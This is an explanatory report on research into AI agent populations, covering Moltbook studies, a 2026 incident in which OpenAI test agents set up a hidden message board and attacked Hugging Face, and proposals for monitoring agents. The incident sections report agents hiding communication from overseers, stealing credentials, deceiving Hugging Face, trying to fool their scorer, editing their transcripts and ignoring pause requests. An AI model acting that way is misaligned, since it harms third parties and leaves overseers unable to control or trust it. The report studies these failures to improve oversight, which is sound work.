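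| Study | Data end on | Posts | Posts with a comment | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January | 13,875 | 94.6% | 19.7% |
| Ming Li and colleagues | 8 February | 290,251 | 81% | Not given |
| Ning Li | 10 February | 226,938 | Not given | 1.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | 28 February | 1,044,201 | 34.4% | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 1,312,238 | 40.4% | 3.3% |

The first row alone gives the impression that agents answer nearly everything, but the rate later fell. Much of the fall came from a craze for minting tokens, in which agents published short blocks of code to claim units of a Moltbook currency. Feng and colleagues counted 356,389 such posts on 9 February, or 96 per cent of that day's total. Ning Li described a collection of posts up to 10 February as complete, yet it contains fewer posts than Feng and colleagues found for 9 February alone.

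Missing comments also tend to lower measured reciprocity, because a link counts as reciprocal only if the data include the comments going both ways. If a dataset keeps a random tenth of the links, it keeps only a hundredth of the reciprocal pairs, and measured reciprocity falls to a tenth of its true value. Ning Li had the text of 11.6 per cent of comments, so the reciprocity figure of 1.1 per cent is probably too low, although those comments were not a random sample. Holtz's figure may be higher partly because he counted replies to comments as well as comments on posts.

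#### Rewards

Feng and colleagues concluded that agents respond strongly to social rewards. For each agent, they calculated the share of posts that came after its most upvoted one. This averaged about 60 per cent for the agents with the most karma (a running total of approval) and fell to about 35 per cent for those near the middle of the ranking. Even if upvotes had no effect and each of an agent's *n* posts was equally likely to be the most upvoted, an average share of (*n* − 1)/2*n* would come later. That is 43 per cent for an agent with seven posts, the average in their data. Most of the range is therefore close to what chance would produce, and Feng and colleagues did not compare their results with this baseline. The faster heartbeat would also have made agents post more after an early success, with or without upvotes.

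They also found that 71 per cent of 9,214 agents wrote posts less like their own personality descriptions after their most popular post. But an agent that joined the token craze later in the month would show the same change.

Ming Li and colleagues used a better control. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and measured whether the agent's next ten posts moved closer to the high-scoring posts and away from the low-scoring ones. They then repeated the calculation with the scores randomly shuffled. The results were almost the same, so votes seemed to have no effect on what agents wrote. Commenting on a post also did not make an agent's later posts more similar to it, compared with a random post from the same day.

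Their definition of socialization was also stricter. They counted only adaptation caused by sustained interaction, beyond any drift that would have happened anyway, while Feng and colleagues counted any change after a reward. But the stricter tests require 20 to 40 posts per agent, and the average author in the data had published 7.5. The most prolific agents also changed least, so the tests may have excluded the accounts most likely to adapt.

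The difficulty of telling who is acting affects both results. Ming Li and colleagues assumed that no people took part. If an agent posts more after receiving upvotes, its owner may have noticed them and told it to continue. If an agent never changes its behavior, it may be a script that cannot read votes.

#### Norms

Feng and colleagues also reported that agents develop norms and enforce them. They grouped similar posts within each large community and used a language model to judge whether each group showed a clear norm. They found at least one such group in 130 of 189 communities. They checked the model on the token posts, which software can recognise from their format, and it identified them almost perfectly. This shows that the model can recognise a template, but thousands of agents running the same minting script don't necessarily share a norm.

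Their evidence of enforcement was 886 posts that discussed the token craze in communities about other subjects. They classified 305 of these as complaints, such as one about "mint spam". There was about one complaint for every 2,000 token posts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues, who looked mainly at votes and replies, found no evidence that agents enforced norms. The 6.7 million comments received only 1,084 downvotes. The ten accounts with the most toxic or manipulative content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. A classifier trained on human debates found disagreement in only 0.01 per cent of the relations between messages, but it may miss the ways agents disagree. These findings are consistent with the 305 complaints, because some agents objected in words but almost none used the tools that would have made an unpopular post less visible.

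### Why resemblance to a human network is weak evidence

In Holtz's data, any two connected agents were on average 2.91 links apart, and an agent's contacts had often replied to one another. Human friendships also form networks with short paths and tight local groups, which are called small worlds. However, Holtz points out that many decentralised systems with no social life have the same structure, because a few long-distance links are enough to shorten the paths. A script that comments on posts by 1,000 different agents puts all of those agents within two links of each other, even if none of them reads the comments.

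Holtz therefore gave more weight to whether agents held conversations. Only 6.5 per cent of comments received a reply, and 34.1 per cent of messages were exact copies of others. Reciprocity was 19.7 per cent. That is below the 30 to 70 per cent he cites for some human networks but close to the 22 per cent that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite for Twitter, so reciprocity alone would not distinguish early Moltbook from a human site.

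### Instructions, and the months after the launch

Zerhoudi and colleagues had more success explaining the agents' behaviour from Moltbook's public instruction files. They recovered 41 archived versions and compared activity before and after six changes. Limits introduced on 8 February cut an agent's average first-day actions from 32.9 to 4.0. Daily posts fell by 48 per cent after a redesigned checklist, introduced around 1 March, included an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while". Earlier files had included a recommendation to upvote good posts, which had little effect. Once upvoting became a step in the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent.

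These comparisons have no control group, and some of the changes coincided with others. In the largest community, posts promoting cryptocurrency fell by 83 per cent after a rule against them was introduced. But other posts fell too, so the share promoting cryptocurrency dropped only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. There is stronger evidence that the limits on new agents had an effect, because the change was large, abrupt and specific to the restricted actions.

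The number of agents active in a day peaked at 33,790 on 11 February, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, contrary to Ning Li's claim that the site had largely wound down by 6 February. But by 9 March, 92.7 per cent of agents that had acted at least five times had been silent for more than two days. The site was still receiving about 17,600 posts a day, and the researchers mention interest from Meta, the owner of Facebook.

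### Records that outsiders did not have

Outsiders could measure how much agents posted, find copied text, link some accounts that acted together and test the effects of published rules. They would have needed private records to work out who was behind a particular post. Moltbook's server logs might show whether several agents shared an internet address, or whether a post followed a download of the checklist. The logs would be less reliable for the period when the access keys were exposed, because a stranger's post would carry the agent's own key.

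Even perfect server logs would not show what an owner had asked an agent to do, because that information is in the conversations and personality files on the owner's computer. For the same reason, readers could use a permanent identifier for each agent to see which agent had posted, but not whose idea the post was.

Later researchers also depend on what earlier ones chose to keep. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), which describes a dataset released in May, compares several previous collections. Some contain raw posts, one removes account names, and others provide only processed data, such as interaction networks. Nobody could repeat the timing analysis on a collection without account names. Li suggests controlled experiments in which researchers know which agents people have prompted. These would show how often the timing analysis is wrong.

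## Investigating the 1,200 AI agents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It started tens of thousands of AI agents on a test called ExploitGym and meant each to work alone. But the agents all installed software from the same internal repository, and some found that they could leave messages there for others to read. Between 8 and 13 July, without instructions from any person, about 1,200 agents used this unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

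### How people found out

Unlike Moltbook's readers, OpenAI had records of the agents' instructions, actions and reasoning on its own computers. It still didn't know what the agents had done until a week after the attack ended.

The first signs came in May. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes a training run in which an agent left a note on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file. The next day, other agents found such notes and began writing their own. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the repository as a message board. They advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

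On 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the repository fail. Security staff investigated the next day, found signs of a break-in, and rebuilt the repository with tighter restrictions. The rebuild also erased the messages. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents had set up a new message board by a different route.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the response did not know about the first message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Like resetting a runaway book price by hand, their repair left the cause in place. It removed the messages but not the model's tendency to look for ways to send them. OpenAI believes the model learned this tendency in training that let some agents work together, then carried it over to tasks it was supposed to do alone.

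Other employees had already seen the message board in May and June, so OpenAI had the data it needed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. On 27 June, the staff on call correctly identified what the agents were doing but misjudged how much it mattered, so the difficulty of picking out a serious alarm among false ones is a weaker excuse for that day.

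Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but did not know which model the agents ran on. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. Meanwhile, OpenAI had the agents' complete reasoning but did not know that they had attacked anyone.

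On 19 July an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity in the company's own systems. While investigating, staff found login details for Hugging Face accounts and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them. On 20 July they concluded that their agents had probably carried out the attack, and OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives outside OpenAI wanted more details, including how the system had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI then let in three outside researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke with nine of the company's researchers.

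*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) relies on two sets of records. The first is a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Each entry could hold only a short text, so agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After the investigators grouped the pieces, over 70,000 messages and files remained. The second set contains about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its written reasoning, or chain of thought.

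Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the transcripts averaged a million words, a person reading 240 words a minute would need 69 hours to read one and 45 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI also raised these agents' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

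The investigators took no other payment, but OpenAI had considerable control over what they could learn and publish. It set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report. The three say that it removed nothing important without an explanation in the text. They also acknowledge that their wish for companies to keep inviting outside investigators influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

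Investigators could not run the model that had driven most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. This ruled out experiments like the forced price cuts economists used to test pricing programs. For example, nobody could restart the agents with correct information about how the test worked to see whether they would still attack Hugging Face.

### How the account changed with more transcripts

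OpenAI supplied the records in stages:

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board entries | What the investigators were still unsure about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Whether the records were anywhere near complete |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | How sophisticated the agents' coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | What agents did on other channels or after 13 July |

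OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those.

Three out of 15 is a rough estimate, compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4 to 48 per cent. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and found the writers of a quarter of them. After allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the 285 transcripts contained about 30 per cent of the relevant activity, so even a search aimed at the attack had left out most of it.

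For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search that returned every ExploitGym transcript mentioning the message board's address. The investigators drew another 100 messages and found the exact action that had produced 93 of them. For six more, they found the agent that had probably written the message or set up the script that sent it, and one remained unexplained. They concluded that the transcripts they had included the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but only a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself, because many transcripts had gaps or ended early.

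A sample result of 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95 to 100 per cent, and 93 out of 100 with about 86 to 97 per cent. Because the board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events, tracing can reveal gaps in either one, but it cannot measure what is missing from both. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication that passed through the repository, but agents also exchanged files on outside services.

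The fuller set corrected some basic misunderstandings. On the first two visits, the investigators took the word PHASEONE, which appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually referring to a coordinator that had sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Until then, they had not been sure that each name always referred to the same agent. Once most of the writers and readers were identified, the investigators could work out how joint projects had developed over several days.

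Agents had altered small parts of at least 96 transcripts, and the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler changes there or on the message board. They also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. All eleven agents that an AI analyst classed as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by then, so the attack had slowed a day before Hugging Face shut out the rest. The investigators think an outside process probably ended the runs that stopped together. If so, OpenAI may have accidentally interrupted the attack a week before learning of it.

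### Chains of thought as evidence

Unlike the regulators who asked traders for their reasons after the crash of 2010, Wijk and colleagues could not ask the agents for theirs. But they could read what each agent had written just before it acted, which helped them distinguish motives that would look the same from the agents' actions alone.

Agents often wrote in their transcripts that the attack was outside their assigned task, and one decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". This contradicts Fortune (2026), which suggested on 29 July that the models may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. Fortune also described the attack as a search for answers, a natural assumption because Hugging Face stores datasets related to tests like ExploitGym.

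The transcripts show that most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by other means. But they believed that the automatic scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so they wanted to learn how it worked in order to fool it. The investigators had AI analysts examine 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. The analysts found that 97 of these agents were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 per cent and the solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

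OpenAI still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since most of the agents had both motives. Wijk and colleagues write that they often found the motives hard to separate and had no time to check the classifications in detail. The ranking of the motives is therefore less certain than the finding that the scorer mattered to nearly all of these agents.

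Stated reasoning is not always a reliable guide to behaviour, as Lee and Park found with pricing agents, but there is some reason to trust it here. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and a search for agents trying to disguise their own chains of thought found none. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, which may be why the agents showed so little sign of trying to make theirs look innocent. But the search could only find plans that agents wrote down, so it would have missed any motive they never mentioned.

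The chains of thought also showed that people could not rely on agents to report each other. A search of all the transcripts returned ten passages in which an agent seemed to consider alerting a person, but only three to six of them were genuine. None of these agents went on to alert a person. Some agents wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, although they had not looked for one. Others raised their concerns on the message board instead.

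Readers of the published report have to take more on trust. The private version for OpenAI contained over 100 passages of the agents' original reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others and marked where they were unsure what the agent had meant. Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. OpenAI later reported that chain-of-thought monitorability, meaning how well others can detect a model's behaviour from its written reasoning, had declined in its September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra.

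### AI agents as analysts

Most of the analysis came from AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's publicly available models. To look for a type of behaviour, Wijk and colleagues used a procedure with several stages:

1. The investigators described the behaviour, such as helping another agent at some cost to oneself.
2. The model read every transcript in sections, listed the relevant passages, and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5.
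3. An AI analyst read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, followed up some of them in the full transcripts, and wrote a report.
4. The investigators read parts of these reports and checked some of the passages themselves.

They ran twelve such searches on the full set. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. Although the analysts had greatly reduced the amount of reading, the three investigators still had no time to read much of the output from some searches, including those on large joint projects and team structures.

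The analysts also made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain. Their published figures contain at least one small inconsistency, which survived several rounds of revision. They count 63,363 messages, excluding files, but this total includes only three of their five message categories. Adding the other two, coordination messages and automatic logs, gives 70,288. The difference doesn't affect the claim that agents sent over 70,000 messages and files.

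Biased summaries are harder to correct than wrong totals. When GPT-5.6 Sol analyzed a transcript, it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent in it. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials and deceived Hugging Face about what it was doing, but the analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first had been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the action. Both analysts ran on the same model, so their agreement added little evidence. On the simulated power grid, comparing estimates from different sensors exposed a false reading because the other sensors were working properly. Copies of one model are likely to share the same bias, so comparing their summaries is less likely to expose it.

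Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol made up roughly 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and other copies were now judging what those agents had done. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the model's analysis but are not confident that they would have detected any. Reading transcripts full of agents helping one another might have made the model more inclined to protect them. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said that the investigators did not believe the model had deceived them but had no way to confirm this.

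Another company's model might have made different mistakes, although OpenAI would have had to let it process confidential transcripts. People were a better alternative in principle. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but they say that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available. The reading times above support this, since even a team of twenty people would need more than two years to read 1.3 billion words. Random sampling would help less than it did on Wikipedia, because a single transcript could take a person almost nine working days to read.

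How far readers can trust the analysts depends on whether someone can check the results against independent evidence. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators built software, largely with AI help, to estimate them from moments when an agent had seen a clock. To test it, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and compared each with the estimate. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, which makes them easier to estimate, but the test still gives readers a good idea of where the method works and where it fails. A person can also check message tracing by looking at the message and the action that produced it.

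There was no such test for summaries of what agents were trying to achieve. One of the report's best-known figures, the total of about 1,200 agents on the message board, agrees with a simple text search, which returned 1,196 transcripts. Another, the figure of 700 attackers, comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of which agents had attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped others to do so. It could change considerably with a stricter or looser definition of helping.

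The analysts may also have made the agents seem more impressive than they were, as Wijk and colleagues warn. The investigators found agents that divided work, assigned tasks and respected one another's objections, but they also found one that announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered. OpenAI's account also describes agents that interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

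Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* concluded more broadly that AI may be becoming too complex for people to audit directly. In this case, the main obstacles were the amount of text and the shortage of time. The investigators could usually understand what an agent had done once they had the right passage and its context. But they needed AI to find those passages, and they could not be sure what it had left out.

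### Terse messages and a false belief about scoring

The agents understood one another more quickly than people could understand them. The first message on the main board, with spaces added and a prefix removed, read "HELP PHASEONE ARV010841 NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA". The agent that posted it had decided that it could not complete its task. ExploitGym required it to use a particular flaw in a program, but no other part of the program used, or "consumed", the data that the flaw affected. The agent explained none of this in the message. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

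Wijk and colleagues often saw agents respond at once to messages that seemed to contain too little information to understand. They suggest that the agents shared much of their context because their models and tasks were the same or similar. The investigators lacked that context and had to rebuild it. On the third visit, the investigators used AI to find where in the transcripts one agent had written each important message and others had read it, so that they could read the message with some of its context.

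A quick response doesn't prove that an agent understood correctly. The agent that had posted the first message later concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising that its own message had prompted them. Others studied why the agents' computers sometimes restarted. They first blamed a shortage of memory, then dropped that idea when restarts occurred without one. After two large waves of restarts, one agent assumed that the next would follow at the same interval and persuaded others to hurry, but no wave came at that time. The agents had good access to their surroundings, but two waves gave them little basis for a forecast.

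The agents wasted the most effort because of a mistaken belief about the scorer. Agents had read the published paper and code for ExploitGym, under which an answer counts only if the agent obtained it through the intended flaw. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the correct answers without using that flaw. They assumed that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify them, and spent the following days trying to get around this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

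OpenAI calls this a "failed metagame", meaning that the agents reasoned about how the test would judge them and got it wrong. Their beliefs about the scoring were correct for the published test but not for the one they were taking. They could not easily find this out, because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer. An OpenAI employee with access to the scoring code could have checked in minutes.

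This knowledge would not have helped the employee predict what the agents would do. Someone who knew only how the scorer worked would have expected them to submit their answers and stop. To explain the attack, people had to know what the agents wrongly believed, and the evidence for that was in their chains of thought and messages. An overseer can therefore understand a system better than the agents in it do and still fail to predict what they will do.

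### Rival readings of the incident

OpenAI's explanation puts more weight on the tasks themselves. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were impossible, and agents with large computing budgets kept trying them. OpenAI had the list of unsolved tasks before it started the July runs, so it could have watched the agents working on them more closely without predicting the message board. This is easier to see afterwards, though, and a task that no model has solved may just be difficult.

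OpenAI also reviewed old training runs with an improved chain-of-thought monitor. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. This suggests that regular monitoring could have revealed the problem sooner. But OpenAI had adjusted the monitor to detect behaviour investigators now knew about, so the result doesn't show how well monitoring would have worked in May.

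Cotra is less confident that tighter controls will be enough. She told Axios that the agents had behaved like students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage to replace it. She called securing only the test environment a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives would be much more capable in six months. OpenAI's response includes stricter isolation, more monitoring and changes to how it trains its models, so she and the company disagree less about the remedy than her remark might suggest.

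Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own technical account, gave a milder interpretation. He told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious as it explored what it could do. His evidence came mainly from traces on Hugging Face's systems. His interpretation fits some of the transcripts. In one, an agent decided not to delete or restart the company's machines because of the ethical risks, but it continued to use its stolen access. An agent can be careful to avoid damage and still be determined to cheat, and someone with only Hugging Face's records would have seen much more of the caution than of the effort to cheat.

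Other critics doubted OpenAI's motives for publishing. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called the company's first disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He said this before the detailed reports appeared, and those include much that embarrasses OpenAI, such as the decision of 27 June. Still, outsiders depend on the company for much of the story. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the repository was rebuilt in early July, and none from the week after 13 July, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems. Their remit did not include checking OpenAI's claims about either period or judging how well the company had handled the incident.

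## Proposals to identify, log and monitor populations of AI agents

OpenAI ran all the agents in its July 2026 test, so one company held the records of their instructions, actions and reasoning. When agents belong to different firms, each firm holds only part of the record, and an outsider may not know which firm to ask. Researchers have proposed remedies such as labels that show which agent is acting and logs that investigators can combine across firms.

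### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three measures that would show who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. It focuses on agents that a company, the deployer, runs as a service for its customers. The deployer can see all of an agent's inputs and outputs, but a bank or shop that the agent contacts can see only its own dealings with that agent.

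An agent identifier is a label on an agent's output, such as a watermark in an image or a line of text in a request to a website. It may show only that some agent was involved, or it may identify a particular one. The deployer attaches the label, and the other party to the transaction can read it. The label can also link to an "agent card", which might list the agent's permissions, its test results and the people responsible for it. A regulator that received reports of a scam could use the card to find the deployer and ask it to shut the agent down. The identifier doesn't show whether the agent's owner wanted the action or what the agent was doing elsewhere.

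In real-time monitoring, a program checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks anything suspicious. Either the deployer or the service that the agent contacts can run the program, and neither has to store the activity afterwards. Monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on sending out customer data, and it misses harm that nobody could recognise at the time. Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest that a monitor could also watch groups of agents, for example by treating correlated price movements as a sign of collusion. That signal would probably cause many false alarms, because sellers' prices also move together when their costs change.

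Activity logs let people check what an agent did when they have a reason to. The deployer's log may better show how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, while the tool provider's log may better show the effects of the tool itself. Some logs would have to outlast the agent, because harm may appear late or a second agent may have continued the first one's work. Logs don't show why an agent acted unless they include its written reasoning, and they are useful only if someone can read them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by Noam Kolt, who also worked on the visibility paper, argues that agents may be more transparent than human agents because they can record their activity in such detail, but that they operate too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

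### Systems outside the agents

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, added proposals for shared systems that influence how agents deal with one another and with people. They compare these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, which can make roads safer without changing how anyone learns to drive. Five of the proposals would affect what people can know:

| Proposal | What it tells people | Who holds the data | What it leaves open |
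|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Which person or company answers for an agent | A platform or a trusted intermediary | Whether they asked for a particular action |
| Certification | Whether someone has checked a claim, such as which tools the agent can use | The certifier and anyone who reads the certificate | How the agent will behave in future |
| Agent channel | How agents use a service, separately from people | The service provider | Which agents use the ordinary website instead |
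| Oversight layer | Which actions need a decision before they go ahead | The user or the user's employer | Harmful actions that trigger no warning |
| Incident reporting | What harm agents have done to others | Whoever runs the reporting system | Harm that nobody recognises or reports |

A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. A 2009 study found that the websites it had certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites it had not certified, perhaps because the worst sites had the most to gain from a certificate.

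Incident reports could cover agents that people run on their own computers, where no deployer can watch them. The 2025 paper expresses the hope that agents will also report one another, since they may see incidents that no person does. The few agents that considered alerting a person in July 2026 never did. Some of them had written that they had no way to report, and a reporting system would give them one.

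### Three firms and 40 pumps

Suppose that three firms, Ash, Birch and Cedar, trade in pumps, and that each has an AI agent to handle its orders. One morning the following happens:

1. At 9.00 Ash's agent orders 40 pumps from Birch, whose agent has said that they are available.
2. At 9.01 Birch's agent, which has no pumps in stock, orders 40 from Cedar to fill Ash's order.
3. At 9.02 Cedar's agent, which has none either, orders 40 from Ash. Ash's agent says that they are available, because 40 are due from Birch.

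Each firm has now bought 40 pumps and sold 40 pumps, and none of them has a pump. Each order appears only in the logs of its buyer and its seller:

| Order | Ash's log | Birch's log | Cedar's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash buys from Birch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Birch buys from Cedar | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cedar buys from Ash | Yes | No | Yes |

Ash sees a purchase from Birch and a sale to Cedar, just as it would if Birch had the pumps in stock. Identifiers let Ash confirm that a real company is responsible for Birch's agent. Ash's monitor compares the order with a spending cap and a list of approved suppliers, and finds nothing wrong. When the pumps don't arrive, Ash's log records only that its agent placed one ordinary order and accepted another. The other two firms' logs record the same for their agents.

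Any two of the logs together contain all three orders and reveal the circle, if they identify the agents in the same way. If Birch's log lists Cedar's agent as "supplier 7" and Cedar's log has only a session number, an investigator must match the entries by time and quantity, which would be easy with three orders but unreliable with thousands of similar ones.

The firms could share only part of their records. Chan and colleagues (2024) distinguish between totals, records without names and fully identifiable records. A total would mislead an observer here, because orders for 120 pumps in two minutes look like strong demand. Records that replaced each firm's name with a consistent code would reveal the circle of orders, even without prices. This is an informal case of functional observability, since the investigator only wants to know whether a chain of orders leads back to its start.

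The pooled logs would still not be enough to explain the failure. Each agent used "available" for pumps it expected to receive, but a buyer would normally take the word to mean pumps already in the warehouse. To discover the difference, somebody would have to learn what the word meant in each firm's stock system.

### The population-scale monitoring gap

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls the pump firms' problem a "population-scale monitoring gap". The gap occurs when an organisation can fully observe its own agents but not the wider pattern they may be part of. The framework, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, cites *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) for this idea.

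The framework gives the example of a market such as insurance, where many customers have agents that look for the best price. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it at once. The insurer raises its price in response to the surge in demand, so the agents all move to the next cheapest insurer, which does the same. Every agent has done what its owner wanted, and a customer who checked their own agent's log would find only sensible choices.

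Who could close the gap depends on who governs the agents. If several organisations have agreed on common rules, those rules could require each one to report incidents and send data to a shared monitor. Each organisation could also cryptographically sign its part of the log, so that others could detect later changes. Reid and colleagues point out that a signature shows that an organisation vouched for a record, not that the recorded action took place. The open internet may have no common rules and no platform between the agents, in which case nobody could run the monitor. Tomašev and colleagues suggest decentralised governance and "mission economies", in which agents coordinate around a collective goal. According to the framework, nobody has deployed either at scale.

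Pooling data also adds to what people have to read. The framework uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster than people can review their actions. Reviewers then trust the agents too readily, tire of repeated requests and may start approving requests by reflex. This can go on for a long time before a serious mistake gets through, so the framework recommends testing the reviewers. Suppose a manager adds 50 faulty orders to the queue, once when reviewers have plenty of time and once on a normal day. If they catch 45 in the first test and 20 in the second, the normal workload makes them miss 25 more, or half of the faulty orders. The organisation could then hire more reviewers or slow the agents down.

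Agents from different firms may use the same word in different senses from the start, as the pump sellers did with "available". The framework's term for this is "semantic divergence". Agents that work together for a long time may also abandon ordinary language for shorter formats that people cannot follow. The framework's term for this is "legibility collapse".

Firms can reduce the first problem by agreeing on definitions and a standard message format, although the sender and receiver can still interpret a field labelled "deadline" differently. For the second, they can require agents to attach a plain-language explanation to each message, but Reid and colleagues concede that the explanation may not match the agent's reasoning.

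### Whether human oversight can work at this scale

Some researchers doubt that people can usefully review what large groups of agents do, and would put more effort into limiting what the agents can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that approval becomes largely a formality when a reviewer lacks usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene or a way to change the outcome. It argues for systems that restrict what agents can do without further authorisation and direct people's attention to the decisions with the largest potential effects.

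The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, says that having a "human in the loop" is often impractical because some decisions happen too quickly and people tend to trust AI systems too much. Sandboxing, which limits how agents can affect the world, makes them much easier to oversee, but it is not always possible when an agent's job is to act directly in the world.

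Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, are more hopeful about human oversight, provided that organisations design it properly. They want organisations to choose particular people for the job, train them and give them real power to intervene. They also divide the work into layers:

- In real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops individual outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a patient.
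- In systemic oversight, someone studies results over days or weeks and changes the system to prevent future harm.
- In compliance oversight, someone enforces laws and contracts.

They accept that oversight may sometimes be beyond human ability, and warn that bad design can create an "illusion of human control", in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the power. It is less clear how well the framework applies to populations of agents, because its definition concerns the oversight of one AI system in a specific task. It does mention interdependence in multi-agent systems as a new difficulty, citing *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025).

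*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) agrees with the doubters about current practice but recommends better support for overseers. It argues that today's methods weaken people's ability to oversee agents, and that poor oversight may then affect how developers train the next agents. Its remedies include deliberate pauses and displays that help people understand again what an agent has been doing. Foster's *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) also treats oversight of agents as a problem of allocating attention more than of giving commands.

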